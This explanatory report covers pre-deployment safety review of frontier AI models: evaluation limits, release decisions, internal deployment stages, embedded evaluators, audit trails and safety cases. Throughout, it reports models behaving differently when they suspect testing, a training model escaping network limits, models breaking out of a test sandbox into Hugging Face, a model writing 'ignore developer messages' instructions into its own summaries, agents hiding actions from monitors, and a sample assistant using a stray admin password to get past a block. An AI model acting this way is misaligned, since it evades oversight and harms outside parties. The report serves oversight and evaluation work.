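In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen argues that it is very difficult to ensure that test results reveal much beyond the specific settings tested. Mallen is a researcher at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI systems. Anka Reuel of Stanford University adds that each step from a single model to a whole system, and then to several agents, adds sources of variation. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that developers are losing the ability to evaluate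 models when the models believe nobody is watching.

Mallen still gives the results some weight. He sees fairly strong evidence that current models, when they cheat, are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond the task. This is compatible with his doubts about the results, because such a goal would have had to go undetected across many tests and records, in every setting. A fault that appears only in certain settings would go unnoticed if just the tests close to those settings failed to detect it.

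Anthropic accepts much of the criticism. Help Net Security reports that the company wrote in the Mythos 5.2 card that the model's suspicion of tests makes its real behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic replies that it does not rely on any single kind of evidence, since it also monitors training, reads transcripts of internal use, brings in outside testers and examines the model's internal activity.

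Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) explains how these sources fit together. The company considers it very unlikely that a severe, unknown misalignment runs through all of a model's behaviour. It bases this view on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce bad models, its review of the actual training, and the alignment assessment. The report also covers faults that appear only in some contexts, and whether monitoring and access controls would limit the harm. It lists evaluation awareness as one way the whole case could be wrong.

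In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports that Anthropic accepted in November that the new model's greater abilities had weakened the part of its argument based on the alignment assessment, but kept its conclusion because it considered the other evidence more than sufficient. thezvi broadly agrees for now. But if each model needs only a short argument about how it differs from the last, a developer may keep an old argument long after it has stopped being convincing.

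A short calculation shows what is at stake. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that before testing, reviewers think there is a 10% chance that a candidate has a serious hidden flaw. A sound model passes the test 95% of the time. The miss rate is the chance that a flawed model passes. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model has the flaw after it passes is:

P(flaw | pass) = (0.10 × miss rate) ÷ (0.10 × miss rate + 0.90 × 0.95)

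| Miss rate | Chance of a flaw after a pass |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 4.5% |
| 80% | 8.6% |
| 95% | 10% |

With a miss rate of 40%, a pass cuts the risk by a little more than half. In the last row, a flawed model passes as often as a sound one, so the result doesn't change the risk, however many scenarios the test contains. If a flawed model recognises tests and behaves well in them, the miss rate moves closer to the one in that row.

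The same calculation can be used to check Anthropic's reply. Suppose the candidate passes two tests, each of which misses 40% of flawed models. If the misses are independent, a flawed model passes both tests only 16% of the time, and the chance that the candidate is flawed falls to 1.9%. But if a flawed model that passes the first test has a 90% chance of passing the second, because it recognises both tests, it passes both 36% of the time. The chance that the candidate is flawed is then 4.2%, barely lower than after one test.

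Combining imperfect sources of evidence works to the extent that they fail for different reasons. An automated audit, a sandbox test and an outside tester's scenario may all fail if the model recognises that it is being tested. Reviewing the training data avoids this weakness, and reading the model's internal activity is less affected by it. Nobody has published a good estimate of how often Anthropic's sources miss the same problems. A developer could start to measure this by planting known flaws in copies of a candidate model, as Marks and colleagues did, and counting how many all the checks miss.

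## Deciding whether to install the upgrade

A review's findings rarely all support the same decision. A candidate may pass every test for deception, fail one for overreach, and do everything its users care about better than the old model. Someone then has to decide what to do with it, and the options go beyond installing or rejecting it.

### Four possible decisions

For the small firm with the accounts assistant, the choices might look like this:

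| Decision | When it makes sense | For the accounts assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The remaining faults are minor, or other protections would contain them | Install it with the old model's permissions |
| Proceed with restricted access | The faults matter only with certain tools, users or tasks | Let it draft letters, but keep it out of the accounts software |
| Fix and retest | Reviewers know the cause and can correct it | Change the stray password, then repeat the blocked request |
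| Stop | Nobody knows the cause, or the harm would be severe and hard to undo | Keep the old model |

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it offered the model only to a small number of partners that maintain important software, and limited them to cybersecurity work. It restricted access because, in tests, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The model had done well on tests of its behaviour, so the restriction had more to do with what it could do for an attacker. Anthropic notes that its *Responsible Scaling Policy* did not require the restriction.

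Someone needs to check whether restrictions hold. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* (2026) describes an analysis of the controls around coding agents at a typical frontier developer, by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI. When a developer swaps in a new model, the monitor keeps applying rules written for the old one until somebody updates them. A developer who approves a candidate on condition that a monitor watches it should therefore update the monitor first.

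Fixing and retesting is the normal course. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described it to NPR as a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests that leads up to a release decision. The danger is that a developer who repeats the cycle often enough will eventually get a pass. Suppose each test misses a flawed model 40% of the time, the fixes achieve nothing and the results are independent. Then:

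chance of at least one pass in k attempts = 1 − 0.6ᵏ

After three attempts, this is 78%. Decision-makers therefore need to know how many times the candidate failed before it passed. The last test should also use scenarios that nobody used while working on the fix.

A decision to stop also needs a rule for starting again. In August 2026 OpenAI held back many projects related to its model Astra until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Under OpenAI's rule, development of a model at its Critical level stops "until we have specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". *openai has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls this condition circular because OpenAI had never published the standard.

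OpenAI could still hold itself to a demanding standard in private, but outsiders would have no way to tell. OpenAI would be more convincing if it published the required tests and results before the pause, when nobody yet knows which models will fail.

### Who recommends and who decides

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from different parts of the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

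OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had firmer limits. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) reported that the board could veto decisions by the leadership. The framework also allowed OpenAI to deploy a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower, and to develop it further only if the risk was "high" or lower. Fixed ceilings like these are crude, but they are harder to argue with when a launch date is close.

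The April 2025 version gave the leadership more discretion. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase. This is partly reasonable, because holding back a model prevents little harm if an equally dangerous one is already available. But it also lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's decisions.

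Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent is the approved risk assessment that Google requires before certain high-risk internal deployments. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari describes the automated tests and specialist teams the company uses to look for problems in its Gemini models. These provide evidence for a decision but do not determine who has the authority to refuse.

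Authority to reverse an approval is even less clear. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers found that published safety frameworks name no person or team with the power to pause, restrict or reroute a model. Companies may have assigned this power privately. The researchers also found one named role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit finishes, but none that can end that use.

The safety of a temporary approval depends on being able to withdraw it. If the small firm installs its new assistant on a trial basis, the manager should write down who can switch it off if something goes wrong, including at weekends. That person should be able to act without first proving that the assistant is at fault.

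### Anthropic's 24-hour review

For a long time, developers did most of their testing in the period before public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that this was too late and that companies should, at a minimum, test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also urged them to forecast future models' capabilities and to avoid developing models that their safeguards could not handle.

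Anthropic introduced a review of this kind in February 2026. Early signs during training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable, and the company was worried about damage to its infrastructure. For the first time, it set aside 24 hours to assess a model's alignment before making it widely available to staff.

With only a day available, the reviewers ran roughly a dozen checks in parallel, including the replay of a week of internal coding prompts and the sandbagging checks described earlier. Anthropic considered the review successful and began using an early version of the model internally on 24 February.

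Anthropic later admitted that the review still missed the most concerning behaviour, which was rare and required longer agent sessions to detect. Even more than a dozen checks might not have helped if they had all been short.

The decision to proceed was still reasonable on the evidence Anthropic had that day. The amount of access that a day's evidence justifies deserves more scrutiny. A developer could give the candidate to a few dozen employees for the first week, withhold its most dangerous permissions, and widen access as the record of long sessions grows. This would have exposed less of Anthropic's infrastructure to behaviour that the review was too short to find.

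Anthropic's staff used the model internally for six weeks before its limited release on 7 April, and their ordinary work produced evidence that had not emerged in the tests. This benefited the partners who received the model, but the company's own systems had been part of the test. Anthropic warns that, without further progress, its current methods could easily be inadequate to prevent catastrophic actions by significantly more advanced models. With such a model, learning from mistakes in internal use might no longer be acceptable.

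### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI has built its review around the same concern. The process it described on 18 November 2026 includes a safety review before each new stage and uses different protections as a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report on the process, gives further details of internal use.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
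|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments, with no live internet during frontier training | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | The wider internet, Slack, code and company infrastructure, if employees allow it | Alignment, system-level controls and real-time monitoring |
| External deployment | Whatever tools and data its users connect | Alignment and system-level controls |

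The protections change because isolation becomes less practical as the model becomes useful. A model under training can work inside a sealed environment, but to help an employee with the company's code it has to see that code. At each stage, reviewers therefore have to replace some of their reliance on isolation with trust in the model, and they need stronger evidence about its behaviour than they did at the stage before.

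OpenAI is less specific about who decides. It says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, which makes the group's involvement sound optional. A stricter rule would specify which decisions must go to the group.

The stages also depend on the barriers between them. On 20 September, a model in training got past its network restrictions and gained limited internet access, although nobody had approved it for anything beyond the research stage. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

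The company has since built what it calls a control room, which can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an instruction. It works through the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each research team building its own off switch. Someone still has to notice the problem and give the instruction, and an agent can do a lot in the minutes before they do.

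### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Tests can stop a release even when the model is nearly ready. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised. In November, OpenAI confirmed that it had held the model back and said it does this when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

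This is better evidence that a review works than any number of approvals, because it shows that a bad result can outweigh a launch plan. But it is a single case, and the public can't see how many other models were launched despite similar results.

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying public release can backfire if development and internal use continue. A misaligned model that takes over AI research inside a company is already in a very strong position, and by the time anyone reviews its successor for public release, it may be too late to intervene. The post also warns that a large gap between internal and public models could be very harmful.

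The argument depends on a forecast that AI systems will soon be able to fully automate AI research. A weaker version already applies, because internal models write much of the code that developers use to build and test the next ones. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that a model could quietly change experimental results or steer researchers towards dead ends, and this could happen without customers ever using that model. For an upgrade of this kind, the decision to allow internal use deserves at least as much care as the decision to release.

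### When the tests themselves cause harm

All these decisions assume that testing a candidate is safe. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both without their usual safeguards, when the models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that it was as though a new aeroplane on a test flight had crashed into people who were not even passengers.

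Other test environments had simpler faults. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Anthropic searched more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three cases where its models had reached real systems. Two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. In a test that the company Irregular ran for OpenAI, the model was told that it had no internet access, but it did. The test's fictional target had the same name as a real website, which the model then attacked.

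Three cases in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. That would be an excellent error rate if the test affected only the developer, but it is much harder to accept when the test harms strangers who never agreed to it.

A test environment can contain a latent hazard like any other part of the system, such as a small gap that the old model never found. Some checks therefore have to come before the candidate runs at all:

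1. Try to reach the internet from inside the environment, and do not rely on its documentation or on what the instructions tell the model.
2. Use invented targets whose names and addresses cannot exist on the real internet.
3. Confirm that monitoring is running, that the stop control works, and that someone is on duty to use it.
4. Start with the model's ordinary safeguards in place, and remove them only after the environment has held up.

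Testers have a good reason to remove the safeguards eventually. They learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses every hacking task, and an attacker might find a way around the refusals. But removing the safeguards also makes an escape more dangerous, so these tests need stronger isolation than ordinary ones.

OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research environment, reach the live internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. This is a sensible way to find gaps before the candidate does, but a candidate more capable than those models may still find gaps they missed. OpenAI also cuts the whole cluster of computers off from the internet, which helps because a model that gets past one barrier then meets another.

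### A minimum waiting period

Reviewers need time for all this, and competition gives companies a reason to shorten the review. One remedy is a fixed waiting period that companies can't override for individual launches. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed one in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

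As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time and that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also pushed back the full internal deployment of its next model.

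The commitment covers only one use of the model, so taken literally, it would let staff use the model for other work from the first day, including work with the same access to internal systems that worried Anthropic in February. A firm that adopted only this rule would still need a separate review before general internal use.

The wait could give reviewers a better chance of finding rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one long session out of 100,000, and reviewers can run 10,000 such sessions a day. They would have about a 10% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in a 24-hour review, and about a 75% chance in 14 days at the same pace. The improvement depends on reviewers using the extra time to run realistic sessions, but the commitment, as Amodei words it, does not promise that they will.

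Fourteen days is still short by the standards of outside testing. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects published guidance and records of past tests. The EU Code of Practice lists at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and methods of evaluation, twice the ten working days in a fourteen-day wait. METR had four weeks of access before the release of GPT-5 in 2025 and spent about three of them on active work.

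Amodei also intends the wait as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps to build a more capable successor. If every generation needs the help of the one before, a fixed wait sets a minimum time between them, however fast the research becomes:

time per generation = research and training time + wait

Even if research and training took no time at all, the wait would limit the pace as follows:

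| Wait | Most generations per year | Shortest time for six generations |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 12 weeks |
| 60 days | 6 | about 1 year |
| 90 days | 4 | about 1½ years |

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If runaway self-improvement needed six more generations of Claude to reach the level of capability he fears, an assumption he calls optimistic, waiting 14 days per generation would add only 12 weeks in total. He had already compared the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop the car, not just slow down a little.

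His criticism is strong if the aim is to slow AI development. The wait is also an incomplete limit on speed, because the previous model can carry on with the research while the new one waits. The wait looks better as a review period, since it is 14 times as long as the one Mythos Preview had. A company could adopt it for review without claiming that it slows development.

Longer waits would also have greater drawbacks. Researchers would go without their best tool for up to three months, and a rival that did not wait could use the time to catch up or get ahead. If the wait also applied to safety research, it might delay the tools that reviewers need. Anthropic's wording avoids this by covering only research aimed at improving capabilities. But a project to make training more reliable could serve both safety and capabilities, and someone would have to decide whether the wait applied to it.

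Developers often continue training a model after its first usable version, so they could start the 14 days at several points. A developer could also release a series of small improvements and claim that none of them advanced the frontier, much like the five small updates that each fell below a review threshold. The wait also needs a rule that if reviewers find a serious fault, even on the thirteenth day, the clock stops until they have dealt with it.

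### Evaluators inside the company

A longer review would be more convincing if people outside the company took part in it. Outside testers have usually had only a few weeks to examine a nearly finished model. Embedded evaluators work inside the company while it develops the model, and can see training records, monitoring systems and internal documents.

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI illustrates the case for this. Apollo is looking for subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Besides the claim about training incentives mentioned earlier, thezvi lists three that it will assess:

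- Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model did reason about subversion, monitors could detect the reasoning.

An outsider with access only to the finished model could run the tests, but could not see what the model had done on employees' computers. Apollo will also have access to unreleased models and to researchers who can explain them. If Apollo finds a problem in an early checkpoint, OpenAI can change the training. If the problem is found a week before release, OpenAI will mostly have to choose between delaying the release and rushing a fix.

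A pilot at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026 gives some evidence that this access is worth having. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and speak to some of the technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also found a possible way for coding agents to get around security limits and act with their users' full permissions.

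In three weeks, two people found these problems in a system that OpenAI relied on to supervise its agents. A decision to proceed because of that monitoring would have rested on a false assumption. OpenAI says it has since fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

OpenAI also kept considerable control over what the public learned from the pilot. It received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently reveal anything it removed.

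Apollo negotiated better terms. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and readers would then know that information is missing, but not what it is.

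thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he pledged to match Anthropic's offer of access comparable to an employee's. Under the agreements, assessors receive the access that each evaluation needs. This makes it easier to protect trade secrets, but an evaluator may not know what to ask for until after looking around.

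An evaluator's independence also depends on its financial ties to the company it assesses. Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding. This would remove the conflict but might leave the non-profits with too few people for the work.

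Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, and that one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account and says it is still committed to working with independent assessors. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, employees need to know in advance what they may tell an evaluator. Written permission in the evaluator's contract would protect them better than a general promise of openness.

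## Recording the review

An outside evaluator, or a colleague who takes over next year, can check a review only if the reviewers wrote down what they examined and how. The reviewers also need the record, because a later upgrade may depend on a judgement that nobody remembers making.

### What the record needs to contain

| What to record | Why a later reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact checkpoint and its digital fingerprint | Two checkpoints of the same model can behave differently |
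| The full system instructions | A single added line can change how often a model cheats |
| Tools, permissions and scaffolding | Attacks that work in one set-up often fail in another |
| Versions of the training data, memories and documents | Some of these change every day |
| Test code and scenarios | A short description is rarely enough to rebuild a test |
| Sample sizes and the number of attempts, including failed ones | A flawed model may pass if reviewers retest it often enough |
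| Graders, their instructions and their known errors | A different grader may count different things as faults |
| Known faults | The next reviewers should not have to rediscover them |
| Untested areas | Otherwise a reader may mistake a gap for a pass |
| The decision, its reasons and conditions, and its owner | Someone has to answer for it and be able to reverse it |

A hash, or digital fingerprint, is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing a single weight in a checkpoint gives a different string, so two people can confirm that they tested the same model by comparing hashes. A company that rents a model over the internet can't do this because it doesn't have the file. It can instead record the provider's exact version name and the date of each test, and hash its own instructions and settings.

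The record should also include the raw counts. In Williams and colleagues' study of deployment simulation, one mistyped rate reversed a result. A reader with only the final averages could not have found the mistake.

People tend to leave out untested areas because a list of gaps makes the work look unfinished. According to thezvi, Apollo Research has committed to listing the questions it could not assess in its two public reports on OpenAI.

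### A sample hazard entry

This entry is an illustration. It uses the small firm's accounts assistant, and all the figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | H-07: the accounts software's administrator password is in a shared text file |
| Versions | Candidate model, version of 3 March; instructions, version 12; copy of the shared folders from 2 March |
| Test | Ask for a change to a supplier's bank details, which the software blocks; a fake password replaces the real one |
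| Finding | The candidate logged in as administrator in 84 of 300 runs (28%), the old model in none of 300 |
| Cause | All staff can open the file, and the model looks for another route when a step fails |
| Fix | Delete the file, change the password, and instruct the assistant to stop and ask when the software blocks it |
| First retest | Cleaned folders: no administrator logins in 300 runs |
| Second retest | New fake password in another folder: 9 logins in 300 runs (3%) |
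| Grader | The accounts software's own login records |
| Gaps | No sessions longer than an hour; no passwords in emails |
| Decision | Install for letters and invoices only, with no access to bank details |
| Owner and expiry | Office manager; decision lapses on 1 June |

The second retest matters because the first was almost certain to pass, since the assistant couldn't use a password that was no longer there. The clean result confirms that the firm removed the file, but it is weak evidence that the habit has changed. When tested with a new fake password, the assistant still showed the habit, though less often, so the manager restricted its access.

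Someone who repeats the second retest will probably not get exactly nine logins, because a model's replies vary from run to run. To judge whether two results with the same number of runs are compatible, they can calculate:

z = (difference between the two rates) ÷ √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of runs in each test and p is the average of the two rates. If the second reviewer counts 15 logins in 300 runs, z is about 1.25, and chance could easily explain the difference. With 30 logins, z is about 3.5, and something has probably changed. The second reviewer can look for the change by comparing the versions, instructions and graders with those recorded in the entry.

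### Protecting transcripts from changes

The evidence behind an entry may disappear sooner than expected. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a practitioner's guide, notes that OpenAI's published default is to keep API data for 30 days, and that the provider keeps no copy for customers with a zero-retention agreement. The guide recommends saving the whole input the model received at each step, the source of each part, and a fingerprint of the configuration. The scaffolding is the natural place to do this, because it handles every input before the model reads it and every tool call before the tool runs.

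The agent should not be able to edit these records. An unreleased OpenAI model inserted instructions into 27 of its own context summaries, including some to ignore developer messages, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, which relays reporting by Axios. A developer that kept such summaries but not the full transcripts would be relying on an account written by the model it was investigating.

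One way to reveal later changes is to link the records in a chain:

fingerprint of record n = hash(record n, fingerprint of record n − 1)

Each record in a log can carry a fingerprint that depends on the one before it, so editing a record should change its fingerprint and every later one. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (2026) describes a free tool that keeps such a log for AI agents. But an operator who controls the whole file can delete an embarrassing day and recalculate the chain, leaving no visible break. An outside witness can expose this by periodically storing the number of records and the latest fingerprint. The weakness is real, but the tool's author has an interest in recommending a witness because he plans to earn money from such a service.

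The tool keeps fingerprints and redacted summaries of the data an agent handles and leaves out the raw values. This protects private information, but reviewers could not replay a session from these records alone. A developer that wants to replay old sessions also needs the full transcripts, under tighter access controls.

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for frontier training recommend keeping agent transcripts in write-once storage, which accepts new records but does not allow changes to old ones. The Indian Express reports that this is meant to support reliable investigations and prevent accidental edits. Write-once storage can only protect records that are saved to it. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, the company could recover only some of the agent's logs, and it found reconstructing the events by hand impractical. The attack involved roughly 17,600 actions over five days,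 and a person reading one action a minute would need about 12 days without a break to read them all.

### Four documents for different readers

| Document | Purpose | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Internal log | Preserve enough detail to repeat a check or investigate an incident | Reviewers, engineers and investigators |
| System card | Describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards, usually at release | Customers, researchers and the public |
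| Risk report | Estimate the risk from a developer's models as it actually uses and protects them | Company leaders, outside reviewers and the public |
| Safety case | Argue that a system is safe enough for a stated use | Whoever has to approve or refuse that use |

The same test can appear in all four. The log would contain every run of the password test, the system card might give the rate, and the risk report would cover how much damage a login could do with the firm's monitoring in place. These results would support the safety case's argument that the assistant is safe enough to file invoices.

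Anthropic published both a system card and a risk report for Mythos Preview. The card describes what the model did in tests. The risk report combines those findings with an assessment of Anthropic's own defences, because harm requires both an attempt and a failure to stop it:

chance of harm = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds

Anthropic assesses the two parts of this formula separately, without using numbers, and then reaches an overall judgement. For Mythos Preview, the judgement was "very low, but higher than for previous models". A system card alone could not support that judgement, because the same model would pose more risk in a company with weaker monitoring.

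System cards usually have to be ready for a launch, which puts the people writing them under pressure. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company in 2026. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports his view that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little time for care. OpenAI replies that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

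### How an upgrade can break a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that safety cases come from older safety-critical industries. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes how engineers begin a safety case by drawing a boundary around the system they are responsible for and stating the conditions in which it will operate. If the boundary is too narrow, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if it is too wide, the engineers have to answer for things they cannot control.

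Suppose the small firm had written a safety case for its old assistant:

- **Claim:** the assistant will not change a supplier's bank details without approval from two people.
- **Evidence:** the accounts software blocked such a change 400 times, and the assistant never got past it.
- **First assumption:** the assistant is no better at finding a way around the block than it was in those 400 sessions.
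- **Second assumption:** the assistant cannot reach an administrator login.

A new model makes the first assumption false. The 400 transcripts are still accurate, but they come from a weaker model, so they no longer support the claim. The second assumption was always false because of the forgotten password file, but the mistake had no consequences with the old model.

This is a general problem for arguments that rely on a model's weakness. In a 2024 post about safety cases, Anthropic wrote that the cleanest argument that current models would not cause a catastrophe was probably that they lacked the ability. Each upgrade makes that argument harder to use, and the company admitted it was not yet clear how to rule out some threats from models with sophisticated strategic abilities.

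A developer can make such failures easier to notice by writing next to each assumption what would break it. For the first assumption, the developer might write "any change of model". Before an upgrade, reviewers would use these notes to find the assumptions that the planned change breaks, and look for new evidence there. They could keep the rest of the case if they had also checked the assumptions that nobody expected to change.

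### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In its September 2026 proposal, OpenAI said the documentation required before a frontier training run continues should ideally be good enough to count as a safety case. The company called this "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make these cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity nobody has dealt with before.

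In thezvi's outline of the guidelines, staff write down dissents as pre-mortems, in which they imagine that the project has failed and explain why. Senior leaders approve the run, and the documentation lists the remaining risks. After an incident, investigators look for root causes, and the company publishes its findings. A written dissent is particularly useful at that point because it shows whether the decision-makers knew about the problem and what they thought of it.

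thezvi considers the plan far better than current practice but doubts that it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That suits a pre-upgrade record, where failed attempts matter as much as successful ones.

By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects to letting AI development continue whenever auditors accept such a case. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, and that auditors would have to make judgements with no principled basis, under great pressure to let the work continue. Companies could then continue dangerous work with the auditors' approval.

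This is a strong objection to treating an accepted case as proof of safety, but a weaker one to writing a case at all, because critics can challenge an assumption more easily when it is stated explicitly. How much an approval means depends largely on whether auditors ever reject a case. A company could publish how many cases the auditors had rejected and why, so that outsiders could judge whether approval was more than a formality.

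### Corrections and redactions in the Mythos Preview update

Anthropic's risk update on Mythos Preview is dated 7 April 2026. Three days later, Anthropic added a changelog at the front. One correction clarified that a test had covered only one key component of Anthropic's training monitor. Another limited some statements about future risk to failures like those already seen in Mythos Preview.

Both corrections narrowed Anthropic's claims. Someone who had read only the first version might have applied the test's 90% detection rate for reward hacks to the whole monitoring system. The changelog gives the date and section of each change but mostly doesn't quote the old wording. Keeping earlier versions online would let readers compare them.

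The update also discloses errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic did not think the errors posed significant safety risks with Mythos Preview, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. Later reviewers can use this disclosure to see which processes need to improve before the next upgrade.

Anthropic says it removed text from the public version where publishing it could help people misuse the model, or would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. Notes mark some of the removals. An internal stress-testing team and technical employees more broadly can read the full version, and Anthropic promised it to some external reviewers. It asks all of them whether the redactions are appropriate. That is a reasonable check, although the company chooses the reviewers.

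### What the rules require

| Rules | Write and keep | Send to government | Publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A model report with test results and reasons for accepting the risks; supporting documents for at least ten years after release | The model report; serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | A summary, where people need it to assess or reduce systemic risks |
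| California's SB 53 | A safety framework; the full text of anything redacted, for five years | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use; critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | The framework, and a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | The framework and transparency reports, much as in California |

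The framework duties in the two American laws apply only to large developers. A developer that signs the EU Code has to give the AI Office much more detail than the public gets. Its model report includes random samples of inputs and outputs from the tests, so officials can see what the model did. The developer must also state foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risks would no longer hold, which is close to listing the assumptions in a safety case.

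SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. A large developer can meet the transparency requirement with a summary of its risk assessments, even if nobody could use it to repeat a test. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025, before the later amendments, would have required large developers to keep test records detailed enough for a third party to replicate the procedure.

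OpenAI's framework for meeting the California law and the EU Code covers models the company has deployed externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, and only for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes plans to work with companies on technical practices that could later become formal standards. AISI says it isn't seeking to make them mandatory.

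### What internal audit adds

A complete record can still be wrong. An entry may state that the firm changed the password when nobody did. Internal auditors check claims like this and report directly to the board, so their findings do not have to pass through the team that wants to launch the model. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, divide the work into three levels:

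- Model audits check whether test results and safeguards hold up. Their findings go out of date quickly as models and attacks change.
- System audits check whether logging, access controls and incident response work in live use. These change more slowly.
- Governance audits check who can approve, escalate or stop a decision. Their findings last longest and cost least to obtain.

For an upgrade, auditors might pick ten closed hazard entries, find the evidence for each fix, and repeat a few retests. They could also pick incidents from the raw logs and look for the matching entries. This would reveal omissions that they could not find by reading the entries alone.

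The EU Code requires developers to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance and report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but lets them choose who does the work. In 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance of frontier developers went beyond narrow technical tests and security certificates to cover how the companies were run.

By one cited estimate, major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss three releases. A sensible compromise is to audit governance once a year and check the model and its controls at each major upgrade. Making the audit independent is harder. Employees auditing a fast-moving, founder-led company may find it hard to challenge the founders, and an outside firm needs access to secrets the company would prefer not to share.

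### How much to publish

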